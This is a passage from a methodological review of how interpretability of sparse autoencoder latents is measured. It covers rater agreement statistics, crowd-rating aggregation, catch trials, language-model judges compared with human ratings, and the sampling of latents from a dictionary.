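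Careful raters can still get a kappa near zero. If nearly every latent in a sample is interpretable, two excellent raters will say so nearly every time, and their few disagreements will pull kappa down. The sample then contains too few uninterpretable units to show whether the raters can recognise one. Researchers can avoid this by adding enough neurons or random directions that a good share of the units are uninterpretable. They should also publish the four counts behind the percentage agreement, so readers can see how often both raters said "no".

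### Scores on a scale

Basic kappa treats scores of 11 and 12 out of 14 as a complete disagreement, so it suits yes-or-no answers better than rubrics. For scores on a scale, researchers usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the variance between latents divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between different scores for the same latent. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC of at least 0.75 as good, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and anything lower as poor.

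Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat raters' strictness. If one rater gives three latents 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the raters agree perfectly on which latents are better. A version that measures consistency gives 1, while ICC(2,1) counts the difference in strictness as error and gives 0.67. Consistency is enough for ranking latents if the same people rate all of them. A claim such as "70% of latents scored above 8" needs ICC(2,1), because a harsher rater would have reported a different percentage.

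The ICC also depends on how varied the latents are. With a variance of 4 between latents and 1 within them, the ICC is 0.80. If researchers keep only latents that already look good, and the variance between them drops to 0.5, the same raters will get an ICC of 0.33 even if they are just as careful.

This may explain an odd pair of results in *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new autoencoder design. Three annotators repeated GPT-5-mini's task of predicting when a latent would activate, each making 450 predictions across 30 latents. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74. With 15 predictions per latent, that match rate leaves about two mismatches for every five latents. Such small differences can reorder the latents if most of them have nearly the same score.

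Two raters who look at the same page see the same examples, so their agreement doesn't measure how much a latent's score depends on which examples happened to be chosen. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new activating examples for the same latents and scored them again with a language model, the ICC was between −0.08 and 0.35, depending on the score and the model under study. People may score more consistently across different examples, but we can't tell from the 0.87 correlation between Paulo and Belrose's raters, since the two probably answered the same questions.

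### The ceiling on correlations with human ratings

Random error in human ratings limits how well anything else can match them. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that two measures would have without random error, the correlation to expect in practice is:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{human}}\,R_{\text{score}}}$$

Each *R* is a reliability, the share of a measure's variance that isn't random error. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a flawless automatic score will correlate with them at only √0.6, or about 0.77. If the automatic score has a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling drops to √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. So without knowing how reliable the human ratings are, nobody can tell whether a correlation of 0.65 means that a score is mediocre or that it is nearly as good as the data can show.

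Averaging several raters raises the ceiling. If one rater has a reliability of *R*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of:

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

Three raters with individual reliabilities of 0.6 have a joint reliability of 0.82, which raises the ceiling for a flawless score from 0.77 to 0.90. Each additional rater helps less, and six raters bring the ceiling to 0.95.

Some researchers divide an observed correlation by its ceiling to estimate the true one. An observed 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.77 becomes 0.65. This is reasonable with a large sample, but reliability estimates from 30 or 40 latents are rough, and the corrected figure can exceed 1. It is safer to report both the observed correlation and the ceiling.

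### How well raters have agreed

People who know sparse autoencoders well can agree closely on a well-defined question. In *From Input to Output* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues had a language model describe how a latent connects the text that activates it with the words it promotes. Two researchers with experience in the field judged 40 of these descriptions without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores. They agreed on whether the description was good enough for 37 of the 40 (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.83. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 57%, well below the 82% in the earlier example, because the sample included a fair number of bad descriptions.

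They agreed less often when classifying the relation between a latent's input and its output, for example as equivalent or as a shift in meaning. They gave the same classification for 70% of latents, with a kappa of 0.58. In both tasks they judged a finished description, which is probably easier than finding the pattern in a page of snippets. High agreement therefore doesn't mean that two researchers working separately would have written the same description.

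At the other extreme, evaluators barely agreed in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Nine people made 315 evaluations of a system based on a variational autoencoder, which is a different kind of network from a sparse autoencoder, and scored seven qualities, including comprehensibility and usefulness. The average ICC(2,1) was 0.07 and the average multi-rater kappa was −0.02. Even the average of all nine evaluators' scores had a reliability of only 0.38, which limits its correlation with an error-free score to about 0.61.

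The paper attributes these figures to differences in how strictly people with different expertise use the scale, and notes that 78% of scores were within one point of each other. But random answers can produce the same result. Suppose raters choose from a five-point scale without looking, and give the five scores 2%, 8%, 30%, 45% and 15% of the time. Two such raters would give the same score 32% of the time and come within one point of each other 78% of the time, almost exactly what the study found. A consistency version of the ICC would have been a better test because it ignores differences in strictness, so it would be high if those differences were the whole problem.

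Raters sometimes differ greatly in strictness, but this doesn't always affect the conclusion. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a small blinded study of 100 random latents that a variant of a sparse autoencoder had learned from an image model. They compared three ways of generating images that show what a latent responds to. MACO adjusts an image directly until it activates the latent, DiffExplainer searches for a prompt that makes an image generator produce such images, and EnergyDPS, their own method, steers an image generator without a prompt. For each latent and method, four people and two AI models saw four images, described what the images had in common and scored how clear it was from 1 to 4.

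| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

One person's scores for MACO averaged 2.77, while another's averaged 1.02, so the second person gave nearly every latent a 1. Each average covers 100 latents, so chance can't explain the difference. Still, all six raters put EnergyDPS first. If they had no real preference, all six would agree on a first choice only once in 243 studies. They split four to two on which method came second. The paper's reported averages for the four people are 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 1.92 for MACO, but the individual scores average 1.79 and 2.02, which reverses the order.

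The blinding was also imperfect. Raters did not see the methods' names, but they could learn to recognise MACO's images by the distinctive fine-grained noise they often contain. The scale also rewarded images for being visually informative, so a person who simply prefers natural-looking pictures might have given EnergyDPS high scores without understanding the latents any better. But Zhou and colleagues also found that raters' descriptions were most alike for EnergyDPS, which is some evidence that its images did convey a shared idea.

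### Correcting the errors of crowd workers

Researchers can afford to have crowd workers rate everything several times, but the workers make many mistakes. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues developed a way to correct for these mistakes. They studied explanations of neurons in image-recognition networks. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read an explanation, such as "lizard", and selected which of 15 images fitted it. An explanation scored well if the workers' selections correlated with the neuron's activations across their whole range, including on images that barely activated the neuron.

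The 2025 version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimates the workers' error rate at about 13%, based on a test in which nine workers judged each of 300 images with known labels. The researchers deliberately chose clear concepts, so the rate for a typical latent would probably be higher.

An error rate of 13% is disastrous for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 images show a lizard, a worker will select about 9 of those 10, along with about 129 of the other 990. Roughly 94% of the selected images will contain no lizard. The team's remedy, Bayesian rating aggregation, estimates the probability that the concept is present from three things: the number of workers *m*, the number *a* who selected the image, and a prior probability π that the concept is there at all. With an error rate of η, the estimate is:

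$$P = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\pi)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

The table applies this formula to three workers with an error rate of 13%.

| Workers who selected the image | Majority vote | Estimate with a 5% prior | Estimate with a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Absent | 0.8% | 13% |
| 2 of 3 | Present | 26% | 87% |
| 3 of 3 | Present | 94% | 99.7% |

When a concept such as "lizard" is rare, an image that two of three workers select still probably contains no lizard. A majority vote would count it as a lizard and give it the same weight as an image that all three selected.

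Oikarinen and colleagues report that this aggregation reduces the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. They also reduce the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Most random images neither activate the neuron nor fit the explanation, so they favour images that do both, as judged by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They then reweight the results so that this selection does not bias them. Together, the two techniques cut the cost by a factor of about 40. The 2025 version had claimed a factor of 150.

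In the main study, three workers judged 180 images for each explanation, at a cost of about $2.16. The researchers expected the resulting correlations to be off by 20–25% of their value. That error is too large for judging a single neuron, but small enough for comparing methods over 100 neurons from each of two networks.

The team used either the same 5% prior for every image or a separate prior for each image from SigLIP, and the choice affected the results. With SigLIP's priors, a method called Linear Explanations was significantly better than a rival method, CLIP-Dissect, in both networks (p = 0.002 and 0.004). With the uniform prior, the difference was not significant in either network (p = 0.06 and 0.43). Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to learn its explanations, so SigLIP's priors may have biased the human ratings in its favour. If human ratings are meant to be an independent check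 on a model, the prior should not come from that model.

The formula also assumes that workers make mistakes independently. The team tried letting the error rate vary from image to image, which made the results slightly worse. But if a salamander looks like a lizard to most people, three votes for "lizard" are not much better than one. This would be a serious problem with latents, because a misleading set of snippets can lead all the raters to the same mistake, and adding raters would then only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

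### Who should do the rating

The choice of raters limits what a study can find. Crowd workers for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) rated the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. Random latents averaged 52.8, and latents that mattered for a task based on people's biographies averaged 81.5. The researchers acknowledged that their choice of annotators had influenced the results, and expected a truly random sample of people to vary more.

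Raters seem to need only general knowledge for general material, but subject knowledge for specialised material. Experts and laypeople did not differ significantly in Borowski and colleagues' test with photographs, and the annotators for *C²R* needed only high-school-level English. In the topic model studies, financial abbreviations confused many crowd workers, while philosophy students agreed well on topics from their own subject.

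Dictionaries contain latents for material as different as protein sequences and base64, so a biologist and a programmer might each see no pattern in latents from the other's field. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require expertise to judge, and they suggest recruiting experts for such cases.

Researchers who rate latents for their own paper have relevant experience, but they also have a stake in the result. Researchers from another group would have most of the same experience without the stake.

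An easy improvement is to let raters answer "I don't know this subject" separately from "I see no pattern". Hoyle and colleagues did something similar when they asked people whether they knew the words in a topic. If a rater doesn't know the subject, the latent can go to a specialist, such as a programmer, a biologist or a speaker of the right language. If the specialist also sees no pattern, that is much stronger evidence against the latent than a crowd worker's failure to see one.

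To measure the effect of expertise directly, researchers would have to give the same latents to several kinds of rater and report each group's results separately. If they pooled the results, disagreement caused by differences in what the raters know would make the latents look unreliable.

### Patterns in unrelated examples

People often find rules that aren't there. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them test other sequences. The rule was that the numbers increased. Many people guessed something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", tried only sequences that fitted the guess, and confidently announced the wrong rule. A rater who sees only the snippets that activate a latent is in a worse position, because they cannot test a snippet that might refute their guess.

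Catch trials mix in sets of unrelated examples to measure how often raters report a pattern that is not there. The random sentences in the BERT study served this purpose. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and exactly one did in another 11. They therefore reported a pattern in 19 of their 58 total judgments, a false-positive rate of 33% for a single annotator. Requiring both to agree reduced the rate to 14%, which is a good reason to use a second rater even when kappa is low.

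Knowing the false-positive rate *f* makes it possible to correct the headline figure. If raters report a pattern in a share *q* of units and detect real patterns with probability *s*, the share of units with a real pattern is:

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Single annotators reported patterns for 84% of the neuron sets. If they never missed a real pattern (*s* = 1), the corrected share is (0.84 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 76%. This correction is rough because, with only 58 judgments, the false-positive rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 45%. Using too few catch trials is a common mistake. A rater who passes all 20 catch trials could still have a false-positive rate of up to 14%.

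The same correction would leave random directions at 87%, because their top sentences often share a topic even if the direction means nothing. Exposing these misleading topics requires a different trial that mixes top-activating examples from random directions with those from latents. To test whether raters imagine patterns, a study could show them sets of snippets from unrelated latents, with the marked tokens left in place.

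Catch trials only work if raters feel free to reject a set. Raters who have to write a description will write one even if they see no pattern, so the form needs a "no pattern" option, and the instructions should say that some sets have none. Zhou and colleagues' scale had such an option, a score of 1, which meant that the rater could not really see a shared concept. Adding grids of four images, each from a different latent, would have shown how often raters gave a 3 or a 4 to unrelated images.

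Held-out examples can test each rater's hypothesis. After writing down a pattern, the rater sorts ten new passages, five of which activate the latent. A rater whose pattern is imaginary has about a 5% chance of guessing eight or more correctly. If raters see false patterns in a third of meaningless latents, as they did with random sentences in the BERT study, fewer than 2% of meaningless latents would produce a false pattern that also passes this test. The test adds only about a minute per latent, and it is unnecessary when the rater has already answered "no pattern".

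## Do language-model scores match human judgments?

Most large studies of latents use language models to score them. To justify this, researchers usually compare the model's judgments with people's on a small sample and report a percentage or a correlation. These figures can look equally reassuring even though they measure quite different things.

### Three kinds of agreement

A language model can match people in three ways. It can do a task as well as a person, for instance by finding as many intruders. It can rank latents as people do, giving the highest scores to the latents that people find clearest. It can also rank whole dictionaries as people do, which is the match that matters for choosing between autoencoder designs.

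A language model can match human judgments at one level but not at another. ChatGPT found as many topic-model intruders as people did, but often for different topics. The table gives an invented example in which a model ranks latents very well but still gives the wrong dictionary a higher score. The scores are percentages.

| | Clearest latent | Middle latent | Vaguest latent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
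| Dictionary A, people | 90 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Dictionary A, model | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Dictionary B, people | 85 | 65 | 45 | 65 |
| Dictionary B, model | 85 | 65 | 45 | 65 |

Across the six latents, the model's scores correlate with people's at 0.95. But people score dictionary A five points higher than B on average, while the model scores it five points lower. The model scores every latent in A ten points too low, perhaps because these latents depend on earlier text that is cut off in the short passages the model sees. This error hardly affects the correlation, because the latents within each dictionary differ by 40 points.

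Claude and the human rater disagreed about the dictionaries in Anthropic's scrambled-model comparison, described earlier. Claude gave higher scores to the dictionary trained on the scrambled model, while the human rater favoured the one trained on the real model.

### Early comparisons with people

OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL compared simulation scores with human preferences. People tended to prefer the explanations with higher scores, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart. This supports using simulation to choose between explanations of the same neuron, but it does not establish that a neuron with a high score is easier to understand than one with a low score.

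In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues followed up their forced-choice experiments with an automated score that predicts people's choices. It uses a measure of visual similarity to choose the new photograph that best fits a unit's reference images. The score correlated well with the existing human results, and the team tested its predictions in a new experiment with people. The existing results covered the networks' own units, so they don't show whether the score works equally well for latents.

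Paulo and colleagues compared five scores with human ratings of 81 explanations. People read each explanation next to a passage and rated the match from 1 (the explanation was unrelated) to 4 (it described the activation of the tokens). They rated 700 passages in all, at least five for each explanation. Spearman correlations with the human ratings, which compare rankings, were 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

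The other two scores did much worse, at 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for the embedding score. Surprisal measures whether an explanation makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict. The embedding score measures whether a small model represents the explanation and the activating passages as similar.

Fuzzing may have come first partly because it resembles the human task, since both involve judging whether an explanation fits particular tokens. Its lead over simulation and detection could also be due to chance. With 81 explanations, the 95% confidence interval around its correlation of 0.69 runs from about 0.56 to 0.79. Its lead over the two weakest scores is too large to attribute to chance.

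Simulation and detection matched human ratings about equally well, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.44 with each other in a larger set of 800 explanations, so they seem to capture different parts of what people value. If the same correlation held for the 81 explanations, the average of the two scores would correlate with human ratings at about 0.70, as well as fuzzing does alone.

### A 97.3% match and a correlation of 0.74

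In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the three annotators mentioned earlier do the same task as the language models. For each of 30 latents, each annotator read passages that activated it, wrote an explanation of 30 words or fewer, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. The table compares each annotator's 450 predictions with GPT-5-mini's. The number of mismatches is calculated from the match rate.

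| Annotator | Match with GPT-5-mini | Mismatches | Correlation of latent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 12 | 0.74 |

The match rate compares individual predictions, while the correlation compares latents' scores. A latent's score is the share of its 15 predictions that are correct. When a person and the model disagree about a passage, exactly one of them is right, so each mismatch lowers one of the two scores by 1/15.

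How much these mismatches matter depends on how much the latents differ. Let *V* be the variance, from latent to latent, in the number of passages that the person and the model both get wrong, and let *m* be the average number of mismatches. If the mismatches are rare and fall at random, the correlation is roughly:

$$r \approx \frac{V}{V + m/2}$$

The next table applies this formula with *m* = 0.4, so the match rate is 97.3% in every row.

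| Standard deviation of shared errors (passages out of 15) | In percentage points | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.98 |

We should expect a correlation of 0.74 if most of the latents had similar scores. They probably did, because the two designs in the human study averaged about 0.92 in the main experiments, which leaves little room for variation. Scores from the same annotators and model would probably have correlated much more strongly on a sample with more bad latents.

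The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5-mini can do this task about as well as a person. If the annotators all judged the same passages, it also gives a rough lower bound on how often they agreed with each other. When two annotators gave different answers, at least one of them must have disagreed with the model, so annotators 2 and 3 disagreed on at most 15 + 11 = 26 passages. Every pair must have agreed at least 94% of the time.

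The evidence on ranking latents is weaker. With 30 latents, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 is about 0.52 to 0.87. The study is too small to test the ranking of dictionaries, because the 30 latents came from two designs at five levels of sparsity, or about three per dictionary.

Jin and colleagues also rescored five designs with GPT-5, which ranked them in the same order as GPT-5-mini. Within each design, the two models' scores for individual latents correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. The results therefore don't depend heavily on which of the two models is the judge, but both are OpenAI models and may share biases. Switching to GPT-5 also lowered one design's average score by 0.009, three times the gap between the top two designs under GPT-5-mini.

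### Images that don't activate the latent

Simulation needs adapting for images, because an image has no tokens for a language model to read. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided each image into a grid of 16 squares and had a vision model caption each square. Google's Gemma then read the captions, explained what activated a latent, and predicted its activation in each square of new images.

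A comparison with people reported in September 2026 used two latents from photographs of birds, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw the photographs themselves, with the activation in each square shown as low, medium or high. They wrote an explanation and then predicted the activation in the squares of ten more photographs per latent. This took 25 minutes on average, so the study covered only two latents.

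Gemma's predictions were better than the average participant's. They had a correlation with the true activations of 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. However, participants varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for water, so the more accurate ones probably did about as well as Gemma.

The human averages may also be too high. The researchers excluded five of the 21 participants because their explanations for both latents were missing or very unspecific, such as "I don't know". Excluding people who made no effort is reasonable, but when someone looks carefully and sees no pattern, that is evidence that the latent is hard to interpret.

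Gemma and the participants tended to do well on the same photographs. The correlation across 14 photographs was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Both did better on water than on branches, which could account for part of the correlation. Because the correlation compares photographs, it doesn't show whether Gemma ranks latents as people do.

The 14 photographs exclude six in which the latent's activation was low in every square. A correlation is undefined when one set of values doesn't vary, so Chiaburu and colleagues analysed the six separately. Gemma recognised four of them, and seven of the 16 participants did better. Those seven had written more detailed explanations than the others, which probably helped them see when the concept was absent.

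These photographs matter because a latent is inactive on most inputs. A judge that often reports the concept where it is absent will overestimate how often the latent fires, and a score that omits such cases will not detect the error. The researchers then used their score to compare 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. The human study covered two latents from one of these combinations, so it provides almost no evidence about how people would rank the combinations.

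### Agreement on a five-point scale

In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (October 2026) trained an autoencoder on whichever layer matters most for predicting the next token. They also tested a different use of language models, in which GPT-4o rated latents from 1 to 5 on the scale from *Llama Scope*. For 100 random latents, they compared its ratings with those of people who followed the same instructions.

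The ratings were identical for 91 latents, one point apart for seven and two points apart for the other two. High ratings were common, so some of this agreement would have happened by chance. Suppose 60% of latents get a 5, 28% a 4, 10% a 3 and 2% a 2, for an average close to the 4.44 that GPT-4o gave the new design. Two judges who assigned ratings at random in these proportions would agree 45% of the time. An agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of about 0.84, which is still very good.

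The agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and people's is surprisingly good for a scale that distinguishes "one or two deviating examples" from "quite a few". The paper doesn't report how many people took part, how well they agreed with each other, or whether they gave their ratings before seeing GPT-4o's. If they saw its ratings first, the agreement would be much less impressive.

Zeng and colleagues also asked the people and GPT-4o to classify each latent by what triggers it, such as a single word or a concept expressed in different words. They report only the totals for each category. People put 42 latents in the category for concepts and GPT-4o put 38 there, and the differences in the other categories were similarly small. The totals imply that people and GPT-4o classified at least six latents differently, but the number could be much higher if the disagreements mostly cancelled out in the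 totals.

GPT-4o's ratings averaged 4.44 for the new design and 4.25 for the next best. In the human check, the differences between its ratings and people's add up to 11 points over 100 latents, so they could shift an average by at most 0.11. If GPT-4o rated the new design 0.11 too high and the next best 0.11 too low, the lead of 0.19 would disappear. This is an extreme case, but the paper could have ruled it out by reporting people's average ratings for each design.

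### Errors that agreement can hide

People and models can agree because they make the same mistake. In the *ScopeSAE* check, both judged latents from the passages that activated them most strongly. If those passages share a topic by accident, as they did for neuron 221 in BERT, a person and GPT-4o may both give the latent a 5. Their agreement would then show only that those passages fit a pattern, which the latent's other activations may not follow.

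A latent from Paulo and colleagues shows how this can happen with explanations. Its explanation refers to verbs that connect a subject with further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing, and the latent fires on "is needed" in a sentence about software. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked words were usually such verbs. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because many other passages contain them too. A person who rated the explanation next to the marked words would probably have rated it as highly as the fuzzing judge did.

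There is good evidence that scores based on prediction don't reward an explanation just for being fluent. When Paulo and colleagues assigned explanations to latents at random, the median score was 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, compared with about 0.75 for the real explanations. The random explanations were presumably just as fluent, but they were useless for predicting activations.

Ratings are more vulnerable to this problem. In *ScopeSAE*, GPT-4o describes a latent and rates it in the same reply, so it may give a high rating because it has just written a convincing description. The procedure does not test the description on new passages. Catch trials, like those suggested earlier for human raters, would show how often GPT-4o gives a 4 or a 5 to unrelated passages.

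The studies so far offer little sign that models find patterns people can't. In Jin and colleagues' study, people who had written their own explanations made nearly the same predictions as GPT-5-mini. Gemma outscored the average participant in the bird study, but most participants also identified branches and water. They found it harder to predict the activation in every square, so Gemma's higher score probably reflects the difficulty of that task more than a pattern that only Gemma could find.

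A better model, with specialist knowledge of thousands of subjects, might recognise latents that no single rater would. Researchers could look for latents with high model scores and low human scores, then give the model's explanations to new raters. If an explanation helps them predict the activations, people can interpret the latent with some help. If it doesn't, the model's score is weak evidence that people can understand the latent.

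### Using concept annotations instead of raters

In June 2026, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues avoided user studies in a different way, by evaluating latents against concepts that people had already labelled in two image collections, CUB-200 and COCO. CUB-200 has bird photographs labelled for features such as bill shape and wing colour, and COCO has everyday scenes with labelled objects.

People only need to label the images once, and researchers can then use the labels to evaluate any number of dictionaries. Because the labels don't depend on which images activate a latent, researchers can use them to measure its sensitivity as well as its precision.

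However, a latent can only match a concept on the list. The branch and water latents in Chiaburu and colleagues' study came from CUB-200 photographs, and most participants identified them easily. But the dataset's labels describe the birds, not their surroundings, so neither latent would have a good match. A low score can therefore mean either that a latent is hard to interpret or that nobody labelled its concept.

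The labels also can't show whether a person would recognise the concept from the latent's examples. A latent might match the label "red wings" well while its strongest examples all show birds on snow, so people might describe it as a latent for winter. Annotations are best for testing whether a dictionary has learned particular known concepts. Before using them in place of human ratings, researchers would have to show that the latents that best match the labels are also the ones people find clearest.

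### Designing a sound validation

People and the model should do the same task with the same material. In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, people rated explanations while the model predicted activations, so a low correlation may reflect the difference between the tasks. If the model is meant to replace people in the whole procedure, both should also write their own explanations, as in *C²R*. If the model will only judge explanations, both should judge the same ones.

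The sample should include enough latents to estimate the correlation precisely, and some of them should be hard to interpret. With 30 latents, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.85. With 100 latents the interval narrows to 0.58 to 0.79, and with 300 to 0.64 to 0.75. Researchers can cover the whole range by drawing equal numbers of latents with low, middle and high model scores. They should report that they sampled this way, because the correlation will be higher than in a random sample from the same dictionary.

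Several people should judge every latent independently, before they see the model's answers. Their agreement with each other is the standard for judging the model, and it can be used to estimate the reliability ceiling on the correlation between model and human scores. A model that matches people 90% of the time is an excellent substitute if people match each other 90% of the time, but a poor one if they match each other 99% of the time.

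Anyone who plans to compare designs also needs to check whether the language model ranks whole dictionaries in the same order as people do. This takes at least five dictionaries, because two random rankings of three would match one time in six, compared with one in 120 for five. Some should be dictionaries that people are likely to rate badly, such as one with a frozen encoder or one trained on a scrambled model. If the language model gives those high scores and people don't, small differences in its scores for good designs can't be trusted either.

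Such a test is feasible. If three raters each spent three minutes on every latent, testing 60 latents from each of five dictionaries would take 45 hours of rating. By comparison, Jin and colleagues used 300 hours of processor time to train their autoencoders.

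## What does a sample of latents say about the whole dictionary?

Raters can score only a small part of a large dictionary, often between 30 and 200 latents. Researchers then report the result as a property of the whole dictionary, for example that 70% of its latents are interpretable. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how many latents the raters scored, which latents could enter the sample, and how much a latent's score would change if someone scored it again.

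### How many latents a study needs

The standard error formula for intruder scores applies here too, with latents in place of questions. If raters find 70 of 100 randomly chosen latents interpretable, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the share in the whole dictionary is about 61% to 79%. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, so a random sample of 100 is about as informative for a dictionary of a million latents as for one of 4,096.

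Comparing two dictionaries takes far more latents, because both estimates have errors and the difference between them is usually small. The number needed from each dictionary is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{2p(1-p)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *p* is the average share and *δ* is the true difference. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table uses *p* = 70%.

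| True difference | Latents needed from each dictionary |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 |
| 10 points | 330 |
| 5 points | 1,300 |
| 2 points | 8,200 |

At three minutes per latent, one person would need 130 hours to rate 1,300 latents from each of two dictionaries. Having a language model rate all 2,600 would cost about $530 at the price Jedryszek and Crook paid in their protein study, where Claude judged 141 latents for $28.76.

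For average scores, the same formula works with the variance of the scores in place of *p*(1 − *p*). Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents and found a gap of 0.02 between their fully trained and soft-frozen dictionaries. With the standard deviation of 0.12 assumed earlier, detecting a gap that small would take about 565 latents from each dictionary.

A larger sample reduces only the error that comes from choosing latents at random. A rater who is too lenient on 100 latents will be just as lenient on 1,300, and the narrower confidence interval will make the inflated figure look more trustworthy.

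### Per latent or per firing

A dictionary can have more than one correct score, because some latents fire far more often than others. Suppose a dictionary has 900 rare latents, of which 80% are interpretable, and 100 latents that each fire 100 times as often, of which 20% are interpretable. Then 720 + 20 = 740 of its 1,000 latents, or 74%, are interpretable. If each latent is weighted by how often it fires, the score is about 25%.

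Now weight each latent by how often it fires:

$$S_{\text{firing}} = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,y_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation frequency of latent *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the latent is interpretable and 0 if not. If each rare latent fires once, the rare latents fire 900 times in total and the frequent ones 10,000 times. Interpretable latents account for 720 + 2,000 = 2,720 of these 10,900 firings, or 25%.

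The per-latent score suits someone who browses the dictionary for a latent to study, since about three in four of the latents they find will make sense. If they instead look up which latents are active on a sentence, three in four will make no sense, so they need the per-firing score. Most of the studies described so far report only a per-latent figure.

A random sample of latents estimates the per-firing score poorly. In this example, 100 random latents would include about ten frequent ones, which would determine 92% of the result, so the 95% interval would be about 23 points either side. Sampling firings works better. This means listing the latents active on a random set of tokens, once for each time they fire, and drawing from that list. With 100 draws, the interval shrinks to about 8 points either side.

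### Latents that never reach a rater

Researchers usually remove some latents before they sample. Bricken and colleagues left 460 latents out of their analysis of A/1. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they fired on none of 100 million examples, and 292 fired less than once in a million. If 90% of the remaining 3,636 were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, 80% of the whole dictionary would be interpretable.

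Dead latents can reasonably be left out because they have no behaviour to interpret. The 292 rare latents do fire, so excluding them makes the per-latent score look better if they are as hard to interpret as the team believed. Excluding them barely changes the per-firing score, because all 292 together would fire fewer than three times in 10,000 examples.

Researchers can exclude a much larger share of latents when they search less text. Van der Ben and colleagues searched 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each of four text collections. They sampled 2,000 latents from a dictionary for Apertus-8B, a multilingual language model, and found only 264 with an activation above their cut-off in any collection. Their scores therefore describe only about an eighth of that dictionary. If they had required ten activating passages per latent, enough to write a good description, 130 latents would have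 remained.

Filters that seem to have nothing to do with interpretability can change the result too. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether latents that reappear in dictionaries trained from other random starting points are more interpretable. In their sample, 17 latents reliably reappeared, and 9 of them (53%) passed the intruder test, compared with 12% of the whole sample. A researcher who kept only such latents, perhaps to avoid accidents of training, could report a pass rate more than four times as high for the same dictionary.

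### Frequency and the pass mark in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook did not sample from their whole dictionary, which has 2,048 latents for one layer of the protein model Boltz-1. They first compared latents that reappeared reliably with latents that did not, matching the two groups on activation frequency, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where, they report, almost no latent was crisply interpretable.

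They then drew 150 latents from between the 20th and 60th percentiles of activation frequency, 50 from each of three equal bands. They removed nine that were active nearly everywhere or in fewer than ten proteins. Claude judged the other 141, and 17 passed. Allowing only for sampling error, the pass rate is between about 8% and 18%, but this range applies only to mid-frequency latents. If the high-frequency latents are as poor as the researchers describe, the per-firing score for the dictionary would be lower still. They give no count for that band, so nobody can calculate how much lower.

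The researchers disclose that they chose the lower band after the null result, using an automatic measure that suggested where the effect they were looking for was strongest. That is a reasonable way to explore, but their sample can't be treated as an unbiased sample of the dictionary.

The count of 17 also depends on the pass mark. A latent passed if Claude found at least half of its intruders, which means 21 correct answers for a latent with the typical 42 trials. If the mark were only that Claude did significantly better than guessing, 14 correct answers would be enough, and 61 of the 141 latents would pass. The same data could therefore be reported as 12% of latents being clearly recognisable or 43% being more than pure noise, so the percentage means very little without the pass mark.

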